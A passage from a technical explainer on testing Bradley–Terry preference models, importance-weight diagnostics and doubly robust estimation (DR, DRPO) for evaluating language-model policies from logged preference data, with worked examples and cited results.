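The statistic, T, adds up estimates of the squares of these differences, and the test rejects the form if T is too large. Estimating each square requires an estimate of p_ij². One label can't provide this, because squaring a 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged, so the squared label still estimates p_ij. If j won Z of k labels, the unbiased estimate of p_ij² is Z(Z − 1) / (k(k − 1)). T therefore excludes pairs with fewer than two labels.

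Makur and Singh prove that when people compare every pair among n items k times, the smallest typical departure from the Bradley–Terry form that any test can reliably detect in the worst case is of order 1/√(nk). Two labels per pair can be enough when there are many items, as in a sports league, but in preference data a prompt may have only four responses. A team could sum the test statistic T over thousands of prompts, but the theory doesn't cover that sum, so the team would have to find the rejection threshold by simulating labels from the fitted Bradley–Terry model.

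Their own applications also show that a rejection needs interpretation. The test rejected the form for most spans of one-day cricket results between 1999 and 2017, partly because of home advantage. Presentation order can have a similar effect in preference data, which symmetrising removes. The form fitted American football results better over short spans, but the test rejected it over long ones, probably because the teams' strengths changed. Labels collected under several versions of the annotation guidelines could fail the test in the same way.

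Testing the constraint takes many labels per prompt. In the detail example, 80% power on one prompt requires about 160 labels for each of the three pairs. Collecting that many is practical with a language model judge, but few human datasets have close to that many per pair.

If each pair has only one label, the analyst can still test the form by pooling prompts and counting cycles in each direction. Suppose A, B and C are always the longest, middle and shortest response. If the form holds on every prompt and different annotators label the three pairs, the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is as likely as its reverse, because the two probabilities are the two sides of the constraint. In the detail example, these probabilities are 13.3% and 5.6%, and about 250 prompts would be enough to detect the difference. But the test assumes that every prompt departs from the form in the same direction.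 If the directions vary, the departures can cancel, and the test may have no power at any sample size.

The result also depends on who labels the pairs. If each annotator labels all three pairs and follows the Bradley–Terry form, the two cycles are equally common for each annotator and in the pooled data. An imbalance that appears only when different people label the three pairs therefore suggests that annotators differ in taste, not that individuals are inconsistent.

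### Leaving out an alternative

Economists have long tested a closely related assumption, independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding or removing an option doesn't change the relative odds of the others. The multinomial logit model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among several options, implies this property because it gives option i the probability exp(r_i) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all the options. In *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (1981 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 1984), Hausman and McFadden proposed fitting the model to all the options, refitting it without one of them, and applying Hausman's test to the difference in coefficients.

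Hausman and McFadden's example was 1,408 households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. Dropping the households without a dryer left 961 and changed the coefficient on operating cost from −0.013 to −0.036. The test statistic was 20.9, above the 5% critical value of 12.6. They stress that such a rejection may mean that the independence property fails, that the model has the wrong explanatory variables, or both. A rejection is ambiguous in the same way for a reward model, since poor features could also cause it.

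The test needs at least three options, so it can't be used on isolated pairs, but it can be used on ranked lists. The Plackett–Luce model, also called the exploded logit model, treats a ranking of four responses as a choice of the best from four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. An analyst can fit scores to the full lists, delete one response from every list, refit, and compare the two sets of scores. Ranked lists are more informative than the dryer data because deleting a response leaves every annotator's order of the others intact, whereas Hausman and McFadden had to discard everyone who chose the deleted option. *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data* (1987) is an early application of Hausman's test to rankings. A variant compares scores fitted to the top ranks with scores fitted to the bottom ranks, where people may choose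 less carefully.

However, a rejection on ranked lists doesn't always count against the Bradley–Terry form for pairs. Suppose A and A′ are nearly identical, half the annotators prefer both of them to B, and the other half prefer B. Every pair splits 50–50, so equal scores fit the pairs perfectly. But B comes first in half of the lists, and A and A′ in a quarter each. A logit model fitted to these top choices predicts that B beats A 67% of the time, but refitting without A′ gives 50%. Samples from one language model can easily include such near-duplicates.

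To test only what DM needs, the analyst can break the lists into pairs, fit a Bradley–Terry model to all of them, and refit it without the pairs involving a particular kind of response, such as the longest one in each list. Deleting a response at random wouldn't work, because the remaining pairs would be a random sample of the same data and both fits would converge to the same values.

Fok and Paap (2019), in *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models*, measured how well these methods work in simulated choices among four options. The Hausman–McFadden test at the 5% level rejected a correct model 15% of the time with 400 observations and 8% of the time with 10,000. After correction for this, it detected a population with mixed tastes only 5% of the time with 400 observations, no better than chance, and 49% of the time with 10,000. Their own test checks whether one set of coefficients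 fits every pair of options, because a logit model implies a two-option logit for each pair. It had close to the correct rate of false alarms, but still detected mixed tastes only 8% of the time with 400 observations and 66% of the time with 10,000.

Another test needs only one fit and one label per pair. *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models* builds on White's 1982 test, which Chesher later interpreted as a test for unobserved differences between people. For a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are linear in features, the test for one feature multiplies the residual Z − ĝ12 by (1 − 2ĝ12) and by the squared difference in that feature. If tastes for length vary, choices between very long and very short responses will be closer to even than the model predicts, and the average product will be positive. The average can also be positive if the true score levels off at great lengths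 while the model's score stays linear, so this too is a joint test.

### Refitting with different weights

Deleting a set of pairs amounts to giving them a weight of zero, and a more general test changes the weights without deleting anything. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training minimises

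Σ c(pair) · KL( g* ‖ ĝ ),

where c is how often people compared the pair and KL is the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. If some setting of the model matches g* exactly, the sum is zero there whatever the weights are. Otherwise the fit is a compromise, and the weights determine which pairs it favours.

The test is to train the model twice with different weights on the pairs and compare the predictions on held-out pairs. For example, one run can weight all pairs equally and the other can triple the weight on pairs that differ greatly in length. The weights may depend on the prompt and responses but not on the labels. In the cycle of three groups, equal weights give a predicted 50% chance that people choose A over C. With almost no weight on that pair, the prediction rises to 68%, although people choose A only 41% of the time.

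The analyst can estimate the standard error by resampling prompts and repeating both fits on each resample. Neural networks add more noise, because two runs with the same weights but different random seeds also give different results. A network that memorises its training labels may change little when the weights change, so a small difference between the fits is weak evidence that the form is right.

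A large change doesn't prove that the form is wrong either, because a limited policy class could also cause it. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO also makes a weighted projection of this kind, but onto the rewards that its policy class can express. DPO's implied reward is β log(π/π_ref), so a network can represent the right reward only if it can represent the right policy.

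Their example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry form exactly. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0 and chooses each response a third of the time. With β = 1, the implied rewards are θ, −θ and 0, up to a shared constant. Raising response 1 above response 3 therefore pushes response 2 below response 3 by the same amount, and no value of θ gives the true order of 2, 1, 3. Minimising the weighted sum for three sets of counts gives:

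| Relative counts (1–2, 2–3, 1–3) | 1 beats 2 | 2 beats 3 | 1 beats 3 | Policy's mean reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True preferences | 27% | 88% | 73% | 2.00 (reference policy) |
| 1, 1, 1 | 30% | 60% | 40% | 2.17 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 27% | 62% | 38% | 2.19 |
| 1, 1, 10 | 69% | 40% | 60% | 1.90 |

In the last row, DPO's training data consists mostly of response 1 beating response 3. DPO raises θ to fit these comparisons, which ranks the second-best response above the best one and leaves the policy worse than the reference policy. The reversal begins once people compare 1 with 3 about 3.65 times as often as each of the other pairs. More labels in the same proportions would not help, and neither would a better π̂_ref, since the reference policy is known exactly and covers every response.

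A general preference model would be the wrong repair here, because three free scores fit these preferences perfectly. The team can distinguish the two faults by repeating the reweighting test with a more flexible reward model. If the sensitivity to weights disappears, the original model lacked capacity. If it persists even when every response has its own free score, the Bradley–Terry form is wrong. Where prompts have too few responses to fit free scores, the team can compare a larger Bradley–Terry model with a general preference model of similar size on held-out labels.

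Gopalan and colleagues instead give DPO extra variables during training, which let the implied reward go beyond what the policy can represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% with the extra variables. The gain suggests that limited policy classes matter in practice, but it doesn't show how much of DPO's error they cause.

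Data can also pass the test regardless of what people prefer. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry form holds automatically if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two separate sources. The score is then the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the chosen source to its probability under the rejected source. The data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 come close to this design, since the chosen responses come from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model.

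### When a wrong form still gives the right win rate

Rejecting the Bradley–Terry form doesn't mean that DM is wrong. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues about preferences that depend on something the learner doesn't observe, such as who is judging. Under the theorem, a Bradley–Terry model trained on uniformly drawn pairs ranks responses by their average probability of winning, known as the Borda count, rather than their average utility. The Borda ranking is more useful for estimating a win rate.

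The agreement can go beyond the ranking. Suppose the training pairs are independent draws from π_ref and the model can give every response its own score. At the best fit, a small change in the score of y can't improve the likelihood, so the residuals of all the pairs that involve y must average to zero. For every prompt and response y, this means

E[ ĝ(X, y, Y2) ] = E[ g*(X, y, Y2) ], with Y2 from π_ref.

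The right-hand side is y's true win rate against the reference policy. DM averages the left-hand side over the target policy's responses. With unlimited data, it is therefore correct for any target policy that the reference policy covers, even if ĝ is wrong about every individual pair. The reward-side gap is also zero. In the cycle of three groups, if the reference policy writes A, B and C equally often, a policy that always writes A has a true win rate of 0.50, and DM gives 0.50.

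This protection disappears if the mix of training pairs differs from that of independent draws. If the team trains only on A–B and B–C pairs, DM gives the same policy a win rate of 0.59. Developers who select pairs for large differences in quality, or who always match a strong model against a weak one, can create this imbalance. If the labels cover all the relevant pairs, reweighting them to match independent draws from π_ref fixes this win rate without abandoning the Bradley–Terry form. A team that wants win rates against other opponents needs ĝ to be right about individual pairs, which requires the general preference model.

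## Checking the reference policy through its importance weights

The other component that can be misspecified is π̂_ref, and checking it takes no human labels. The analyst needs the logged responses, new responses from the target policy to the same prompts, and the probabilities that the target policy and π̂_ref assign to both sets of responses.

Let ρ(y) = π_ref(y|X) / π̂_ref(y|X). If ρ is 1.25, the author writes the response 25% more often than π̂_ref implies. Given coverage, any function f of the prompt and the response satisfies

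E[ ŵ(Y) f(X, Y) ] − E[ f(X, y) ] = E[ (ρ(y) − 1) f(X, y) ], with Y from π_ref and y from π.

The analyst can estimate the left side from data. If π̂_ref is correct, the right side is zero for every f, so any f provides a test. Each test detects only errors related to its f. The policy-side gap uses ĝ's predicted win rates as f.

### The average weight

The simplest choice is f = 1, which tests whether the weights average to 1. The policy-side gap tests the same thing when ĝ always outputs ½. In the earlier example, where the reference policy writes A half the time and the target policy writes it 80% of the time, a π̂_ref(A) of 0.4 gives weights that average 1.167. The gap is then −0.083 with the constant ĝ and −0.107 with the correct ĝ.

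An average above 1 tends to go with overestimates. Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *JUBILEE*, simulated a lender that chooses how to contact borrowers, and estimated the value of other policies from its records. They chose whichever of two settings of their assignment model kept the average weight closer to 1. The average still exceeded 1 in control runs, and the weighted estimate was 9 to 14 dollars per decision too high for every policy. For a policy of visiting borrowers at home, worth about 260 dollars per decision, dividing the weights by their average changed the error from +14.1 to −0.7 dollars in one simulated world and from +10.7 to −3.5 dollars in the other.

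Dividing the weights by their average, called self-normalisation, makes the check useless because the new weights average exactly 1 whatever π̂_ref is. In the two-response example, the weights become 1.714 and 0.286, and the weighted estimate is 0.571 when the truth is 0.56. An error remains, but the analyst can no longer detect it from the average. The analyst should therefore compute the average before normalising.

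Even without normalisation, a wrong π̂_ref can pass this check. If a team uses the target policy itself as π̂_ref because of a mislabelled file, every weight is 1 and so is the average, but the weighted estimate is ½ for any target policy. A correct π̂_ref can also fail. If the policy that wrote the data could never have produced 10% of the target policy's responses, the correct weights average 0.9 because of the gap in coverage.

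### Balance tests

A balance test uses a more informative f, such as the length of the response or whether it contains a list. The weighted average of f in the log should match its plain average over new responses from the target policy. In the mislabelled example, the weighted share of A in the log is 50%, while the target policy produces A 80% of the time. The normalised weights of 1.714 and 0.286 also fail the test, because they give A a share of 86%.

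If f depends only on the prompt, both sides use the same prompts, so the weights should average 1 within each topic. If half the prompts are about coding, weights that average 1.2 on coding prompts and 0.8 on everything else still average 1 overall. This could happen if the author had special instructions for code that π̂_ref lacks.

For the standard error, the analyst can compute ½[ŵ1 f(Y1) + ŵ2 f(Y2)] − f(y) for each record and cluster by prompt, as for the gaps. Testing twenty features requires a correction for multiple tests. Sant'Anna and Song (2016), in *Specification Tests for the Propensity Score*, cite work by Lee showing that balance tests can have the wrong false-alarm rate when analysts skip this correction or ignore the estimation error in the probabilities, or when overlap is poor. They also note that a finite list of features leaves infinitely many kinds of error undetected.

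### Self-evaluation

Self-evaluation applies the estimator to the policy that produced the data, whose value the analyst already knows. Dudík and colleagues did this with search results. A policy chose whether a web link, a news item or a film listing came first, and the reward was 1 if the user clicked on that result, −1 if the user clicked on a lower one, and 0 otherwise. The system recorded the probability of each choice, but practical constraints made the records a "best effort" approximation. With 1 as the true value, the estimates over ten test sets were:

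| Estimate | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IS | 0.995 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| DM | 1.213 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| DR | 0.974 | 0.039 | 0.012 |

The direct estimate is clearly wrong, but its small standard deviation would have made it look like the most trustworthy of the three to anyone who didn't know the true value. Dudík and colleagues attribute the slight bias in DR to imperfect logging, but the evidence that DR is biased at all is weak. Its estimate is about 2.1 standard errors below 1, and with only ten test sets, a difference must be about 2.26 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level.

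Applying this procedure to preference data takes some care. A policy's win rate against itself is ½. If the analyst uses the same probabilities in the numerator and the denominator, every weight is 1 and every record contributes ½(Z + 1 − Z) = ½. The estimate is then correct even if the probabilities are wrong.

The numerator therefore has to come from somewhere else. A team could rescore the logged text with the checkpoint that it believes wrote it, and divide by the recorded probabilities. Each weight should be 1, so the team can look at individual responses as well as averages. If the rescored probabilities are right and the recorded ones (π̂_ref) are wrong, the expected average weight for a given prompt is

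Σ π_ref(y)² / π̂_ref(y) = 1 + Σ (π_ref(y) − π̂_ref(y))² / π̂_ref(y),

provided that both sets of probabilities sum to one. The last term is a sum of squares, so the errors can't cancel as they do for other target policies. In the mislabelled example, where π̂_ref(A) is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the average is 1.56. If the recorded probabilities are right and the rescored ones are wrong, the average stays at 1, although individual weights still differ from 1. An average clearly above 1 is therefore evidence against the denominator.

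### Formal specification tests

Economists and medical statisticians face the same problem when they study treatments that nobody assigned at random. They estimate each person's chance of receiving the treatment, called the propensity score, and weight people by its inverse. Let D be 1 for treated people and 0 for the rest, and let q be the estimated score. Sant'Anna and Song's 2016 test checks whether

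E[ (D − q) · 1{q ≤ u} ] = 0 for every cutoff u between 0 and 1,

where 1{q ≤ u} equals 1 for people whose score is at most u. In other words, among everyone below any cutoff, the model should predict the right number of treated people. The test adds up the residuals D − q in order of q and measures how far the running total strays from zero, using either its average square or its largest value. A bootstrap supplies the critical value.

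The test assumes a random sample, a binary treatment, and a parametric model such as logistic regression. It doesn't use outcomes. Poor overlap matters little because the formula doesn't divide by small probabilities.

A small construction makes the test applicable to policies. Pool the logged responses with an equal number of new ones from the target policy, and let D be 1 if the target policy wrote the response. If the weights are right, the probability of this is

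s = ŵ / (1 + ŵ),

so the target policy should have written 75% of the pooled responses with a weight of 3. The residual D − s always lies between −1 and 1, so a few enormous weights can't dominate the result. In return, the test pays less attention to the responses with the largest weights, which influence IS the most. Multiplying each residual by 1 + ŵ brings back the average-weight check, since the product is 1 for a new response and −ŵ for a logged one.

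One step of Sant'Anna and Song's method doesn't carry over to language models. They remove from each indicator the part that the model's derivatives with respect to its parameters can predict, which makes the test insensitive to how the analyst estimated those parameters. This requires inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter, and the matrix has no inverse if there are more parameters than observations. The analyst should instead hold π̂_ref fixed and run the test on records not used to fit it.

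Sant'Anna and Song acknowledge that their test can't detect some errors, however large the sample. It compares predictions with outcomes only among cases that have the same score, so, like a reliability curve, it misses errors that average out among those cases. In the mislabelled example, every weight is 1, s is ½ throughout, and the target policy generated half the pool, so the test passes.

The double-projection test that Sant'Anna and Song (2020), in *Specification tests for generalized propensity scores using double projections*, developed later closes this hole. It checks that the residuals average zero on each side of every dividing line through the space of characteristics:

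E[ (1{T = t} − q_t(X)) · 1{β′X ≤ u} ] = 0 for every treatment t, direction β and cutoff u.

Here X is a person's characteristics, T is the treatment received, and q_t is the estimated chance of treatment t. For pooled responses, X could be length, format and topic. The mislabelled π̂_ref would now fail the test, because the target policy wrote 62% of the pool's A responses and the model predicts 50%. In the paper's simulations, the test had much higher power than its competitors. It also allows more than two treatments, which suits a log of responses from several known models.

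The 2020 test still requires a random sample and a parametric model, and it assumes that every treatment has a probability bounded away from zero. For pooled responses, this means the weights can't be extremely large or small, a condition that is hard to satisfy with long text.

### Effective sample size and heavy tails

The most common diagnostic for importance weights is the effective sample size:

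ESS = (Σ ŵ_i)² / Σ ŵ_i².

The effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of responses, n, if all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 if one weight dwarfs the others. For weights with mean 1 and variance V, it is approximately n / (1 + V). If the logarithms of the weights are roughly normal with variance s², it is about n·e^(−s²). The ESS therefore shrinks as responses get longer, because each token adds to s². If the log ratio for each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, 200-token responses have s² = 2, and the ESS is about 14% of n.

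Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that an effective sample size (ESS) below half the actual sample size was a useful warning sign. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on responses from an out-of-date copy of itself, using importance weights to correct for the difference. The results diverged from those of ordinary training at step 11, just when the ESS fell below one half. A normal approximation had predicted that the ESS would fall below this threshold three steps later, because it underestimated how heavy the tail was.

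Two other diagnostics look at the tail directly. Sort the weights from largest to smallest and take the top k. The Hill estimate is

ξ = (1/k) Σ log( w_(i) / w_(k+1) ), summed over i = 1 to k,

and the Hill index is α = 1/ξ. If the largest weights are 12, 9 and 7.5 and the next is 6, ξ is 0.44 and the index is 2.3, though a real analysis would use far more than three weights. In a tail of this kind the chance of exceeding t falls roughly as t^(−α), so the variance is finite only if α is above 2, and the mean only if α is above 1.

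Pareto k (a different k) comes from fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the weights above a threshold u:

P(w − u > z | w > u) = (1 + kz/σ)^(−1/k),

where σ sets the scale. It plays the same role as ξ, so the variance is infinite above 0.5. Analysts commonly treat importance-weighted estimates as unreliable when k exceeds 0.7.

All these numbers describe variance, and none can show that the probabilities are right. In the two-response example, the ESS is 74% of n with the correct weights and 100% with the mislabelled π̂_ref. Setting π̂_ref(A) to 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5 raises the ESS to 83% and moves the weighted estimate from 0.56 to 0.50. Choosing the denominator with the highest ESS would therefore select a wrong one in both comparisons. A low ESS usually means only that the two policies differ. But when the target policy is the same policy that generated the responses,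 the ESS should be 100%, so the 26% that one benchmark reported in this case shows that its probabilities were wrong.

Heavy tails also weaken the average-weight check. Suppose the weights are correct and their logarithms are normal with a standard deviation of 3. Half of the average then comes from the roughly one response in 740 whose weight is above 90. About half of all samples of 500 responses contain no such response, and the averages of those samples will typically be near 0.5. When the tail is this heavy, a low average is weak evidence against π̂_ref.

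### How recorded probabilities go wrong

Li and colleagues list several reasons why the probabilities assigned to a response may differ from those used to generate it. There can be other reasons when the responses come from a preference dataset.

| Fault | Effect | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature or truncation missing from the calculation | Probabilities describe the raw model, not the distribution that produced the tokens | Record the probabilities after all sampling settings |
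| Retokenised text | The same text splits into different tokens | Store the token identifiers |
| Wrong checkpoint or missing system prompt | Probabilities belong to a different policy | Store both with each response |
| Several models, scored as one | Some responses look far too unlikely | Average the models' probabilities |
| Filtering | The log over-represents responses that passed | Keep the rejects, or model the filter |
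| Different software for sampling and scoring | Small errors on most tokens, large ones on a few | Use matching software, or record at sampling time |

Small errors in token probabilities compound over a response. For example, top-p truncation drops the least likely tokens and rescales the rest. If the surviving tokens hold 95% of the raw probability at each step, a 200-token response is almost 30,000 times as likely as the raw probabilities imply. Much of this error cancels if the target policy uses the same truncation and the numerator of the importance weight also ignores it. Truncation also reduces coverage, because the policy that generated the responses can never produce a dropped token.

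The error can be worse when the logged responses come from a mixture of models. Suppose two models each generated half the log, and a response has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under the first and 10⁻⁵⁰ under the second. Its probability under the mixture is 5 × 10⁻⁴¹, so using only the second model as π̂_ref makes the weight five billion times too large.

Differences between software systems are the best-measured fault. In reinforcement learning, one program (the inference engine) usually generates responses and another (the trainer) computes gradients. They load the same weights but do the arithmetic differently. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) explains that computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and even a change in batch size can alter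 the order. The programs can also differ in numerical precision, where they round, and whether they compress stored intermediate values (*Where Rounding Happens Matters*, 2026).

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* compared the log-probabilities that the inference engine and the trainer gave to the same tokens. On Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference was small in every batch, but the difference for some tokens was close to 1.0, which is a factor of 2.7 in probability. On Qwen3-8B, the two programs disagreed about the most likely token at one point in a sentence. To test the effect on training, the researchers built an inference engine that matched the trainer exactly, then trained a 30-billion-parameter model with the ordinary engine and with the matching one. With the ordinary engine, the score on a mathematics competition peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.067. With the matching engine,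 it reached 0.534.

The study also shows that the usual estimates of KL divergence can miss the problem. In one set of runs, the trainer itself recomputed the old policy's probabilities, and the estimates stayed near normal while performance was already falling. Both sets of probabilities came from the trainer, so the estimates contained no information about the engine that had generated the text.

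The type of model matters as well. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared an ordinary model with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. In the ordinary model the differences were tiny and consistent with rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding error can change which subnetworks a token passes through, and this produced a heavy tail. They write the ratio of the trainer's probability p to the engine's as

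p + (1 − p)·e^ε,

where ε is the difference in log-odds. An ε of 1 multiplies the ratio by 1.02 if p is 0.99, but by 2.5 if p is 0.1. The damage therefore falls mainly on tokens the model was unsure about.

Matching the software in the inference engine and the trainer can remove this fault completely. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) rewrote the arithmetic for an engine running on four processors and a trainer running on one, and the two then produced identical probabilities for every token of Qwen3-8B.

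If the logged probabilities look wrong and the cause is unclear, a decomposition that Li and colleagues use can narrow it down. They score each token a third time, with the trainer's arithmetic and the sampler's old weights:

log p_new − log q = (log p_new − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q).

Here q is the engine's probability. The first bracket contains only the change in weights, and the second contains only the difference in software. In their experiments, the second stayed roughly constant during training while the first grew. A team that suspects the wrong checkpoint could score the log with several candidate checkpoints. If the sampling settings and prompt are also right, the correct checkpoint should leave only the small, irregular differences typical of software.

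### When estimated probabilities beat the true ones

Importance weights often give more precise estimates when they use the author's observed response frequencies, even if the team knows the author's exact probabilities. Suppose an author writes A half the time, and by chance 56 of the 100 responses in a log are A. If the target policy writes A 80% of the time, the true weight of A is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which gives A a weighted share of about 90%. Using the observed frequency changes the weight to 0.8/0.56 = 1.43, and the weighted share is then exactly 80%.

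If A always earned a reward of 0.6 and B always earned 0.4, the true weights would give an estimate of 0.608 for the target policy's value in this log. The estimated weights would give the correct value, 0.56, in this log and any other that contains both responses, because they correct for chance variation in which responses the author wrote.

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, proved that in large samples the weighted estimate has no higher variance with estimated probabilities than with the true ones, as long as the class of models contains the true policy. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, explain why. When the probabilities are estimated by simple frequencies, the weighted estimate is algebraically the same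 as a doubly robust estimate whose reward model is the average logged reward for each action. Estimating the probabilities adds some bias in small samples, which grows as the estimated policy takes more of the past into account. If the analyst already uses a doubly robust estimator with a correct reward model, estimating the probabilities doesn't change the large-sample variance.

The benefit requires estimating the probabilities from the same records being reweighted. Hanna and colleagues found that using a separate dataset for the estimation was usually less accurate. This conflicts with the advice to fit and test on separate records, which is meant to prevent the probabilities from passing a balance test automatically, as they can when fitted to the test records. In the lending simulation, using frequencies within groups of similar borrowers made the direct, weighted and doubly robust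 estimates almost identical by algebra. Prado and colleagues report that these methods agreed to within 0.3 dollars on the home-visit policy, even when hidden factors in the lender's decisions made all of them underestimate its value by 121 dollars, or 44%.

Estimating the reference policy is also risky with language models. Long responses almost never repeat, so their probabilities can't be estimated from frequencies. A model fine-tuned until it memorises the log assigns each logged response a probability near 1, which pushes the weights toward zero. Hanna and colleagues recommend using a validation set to limit this overfitting. Lee and Paik note that methods designed for a known policy don't account for the effect of estimating it, and they derive a variance for DR that does.

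A small difference between fitted and recorded probabilities therefore does not necessarily mean that either is wrong. In the log of 100 responses, the frequency of 56% is 1.2 standard errors from the true 50%. To see which set of probabilities describes the author better, the team can run the balance tests on new records from the same source, where fitting chance variation in the old log gives no advantage.

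## The case for a doubly robust method in place of a diagnosis

The checks so far all aim to find the faulty component, but a team may not need to know which one it is. If the team wants one policy's win rate, or wants to train a better policy, it can use a method that works as long as either component is right. Xu and colleagues take this position and build a training algorithm, doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO), on DR.

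### Why the two errors multiply

In practice neither component is exactly right, so it matters how DR behaves when both are slightly wrong. Its average error is a product of the error in the weights and the error in the preference model. The error in a weight can be rewritten as

ŵ − w = ŵ · (1 − π̂_ref / π_ref).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Together these give

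|average error of DR| ≤ C · ε_ref · ε_g,

where C is the largest value of ŵ, ε_ref is the root mean square of π̂_ref/π_ref − 1, and ε_g is the root mean square of ĝ − g*. If both errors are 0.1 and no weight exceeds 2, DR is off by at most 0.02. Halving either error halves the bound, so a team can improve whichever component is cheaper to improve, even if it doesn't know which is worse.

In the two-response example with both models wrong, C is 2, ε_ref is 0.2 and ε_g is 0.14, so the bound is 0.057. The actual error was 0.023, compared with 0.06 for DM and 0.107 for IS.

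Xu and colleagues state the result for the mean squared error with n pairs:

smallest achievable variance + O(ε_g / n) + O(ε_ref / n) + O(ε_ref² · ε_g²).

The first term itself shrinks as 1/n, so the second and third become negligible once the errors are small. The last term is the squared bias, which doesn't shrink unless the models improve. If both errors shrink as n^(−0.3) when the team collects more data, their product shrinks as n^(−0.6), faster than the n^(−0.5) of sampling noise. DR then becomes as precise as possible, even though neither model's error shrinks as fast as the sampling noise.

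The bound is weak when C is large. If some weights reach 1,000, two errors of 0.1 give a bound of 10, which is useless because an error in a probability can't exceed 1. The weights were also large when Kang and Schafer found that a doubly robust method did worse than plain regression with both models slightly wrong.

### From an estimate to a training method

DRPO trains the policy to maximise its own DR win rate minus a KL penalty. For each logged pair, one update works as follows:

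1. Sample a few new responses from the current policy. (The experiments used three for summaries and two for dialogue.)
2. Use ĝ to compare each new response with a logged one, and raise the probability of those likely to win.
3. Raise or lower the probability of the logged response in proportion to its clipped importance weight times the residual Z − ĝ.
4. Apply the penalty for moving away from π̂_ref.

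The third step is the correction. If ĝ gave the winning response a 30% chance, the residual is 0.7 and the update strongly favours that response. If ĝ gave it a 95% chance, the residual is 0.05 and the update is small.

When the Bradley–Terry form holds, Xu and colleagues bound how far each method's expected reward can fall short of the best policy's:

| Method | Bound, up to constants |
| --- | --- |
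| DRPO | β + √(v/n) + v/n + ε_ref · ε_r |
| PPO | β + √(v/n) + v/n + ε_r |
| DPO | exp(−c/β) + √(v/n)/β + ε_ref |

Here v measures the complexity of the policy class, β is the strength of the KL penalty, ε_r is the error in the fitted reward, and c is the smallest gap in true reward between the best and second-best responses. With both errors at 0.1, the last term is 0.01 for DRPO and 0.1 for the other two. DRPO also has a version of the bound that doesn't require the Bradley–Terry form. It bounds the shortfall in win rate and replaces ε_r with ε_g.

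The table compares rates, not sizes. DPO's bound assumes that every response has at least some minimum probability under both π_ref and π̂_ref, and its hidden constant grows as one over that minimum. With 50,000 possible tokens and 100-token responses, there are about 10^470 possible responses, so the minimum can't exceed about 10^(−470).

The experiments also depart from the theory by clipping DRPO's importance weights to between 0.04 and 2.5. Clipping does no harm when ĝ is correct, but it stops a correct π̂_ref from fully compensating for a bad ĝ. The KL penalty also uses π̂_ref directly, so a wrong π̂_ref can still pull the policy toward the wrong model unless β is very small.

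### The test with known answers

The film-review experiment tested the estimate by itself. It used random numbers as the wrong ĝ and the model before fine-tuning as the wrong π̂_ref. Xu and colleagues obtained the true win rate of 0.681 by having both policies complete 25,000 five-word openings and using the sentiment classifier to compare the completions. The same classifier, with its scores converted to Bradley–Terry probabilities, was also the correct ĝ.

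They averaged DR's squared error over 500 simulations for each of the four combinations. With both components right, the error was close to zero by 1,500 samples. With one wrong, it was larger but still fell substantially. With both wrong, it was much larger and barely fell after 800 samples.

That experiment used a model with 125 million parameters. A second one used Qwen2.5-7B, and its mean squared errors correspond to these typical errors in the win rate:

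| Pairs | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Only ĝ wrong | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Only π̂_ref wrong | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.208 | 0.214 |

The third row behaves as double robustness predicts, but the second doesn't. If its error were only sampling noise, six times as much data would have reduced it from 0.158 to about 0.064. Instead it levelled off at 0.129. Clipping is the likely cause, since the experiment capped the weights at 100 when π̂_ref was right and at 40 when it was wrong.

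The third row also shows how much accuracy can be lost by not knowing which component is right. DM with the correct ĝ averages numbers between 0 and 1, so with 3,000 independent pairs its standard error is at most 0.5/√3000, or 0.009. DR's typical error was 0.092, ten times that bound. A team that knew its preference model was right and its reference policy was wrong would have gotten a much more accurate estimate by dropping the correction.

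### Summaries and dialogue

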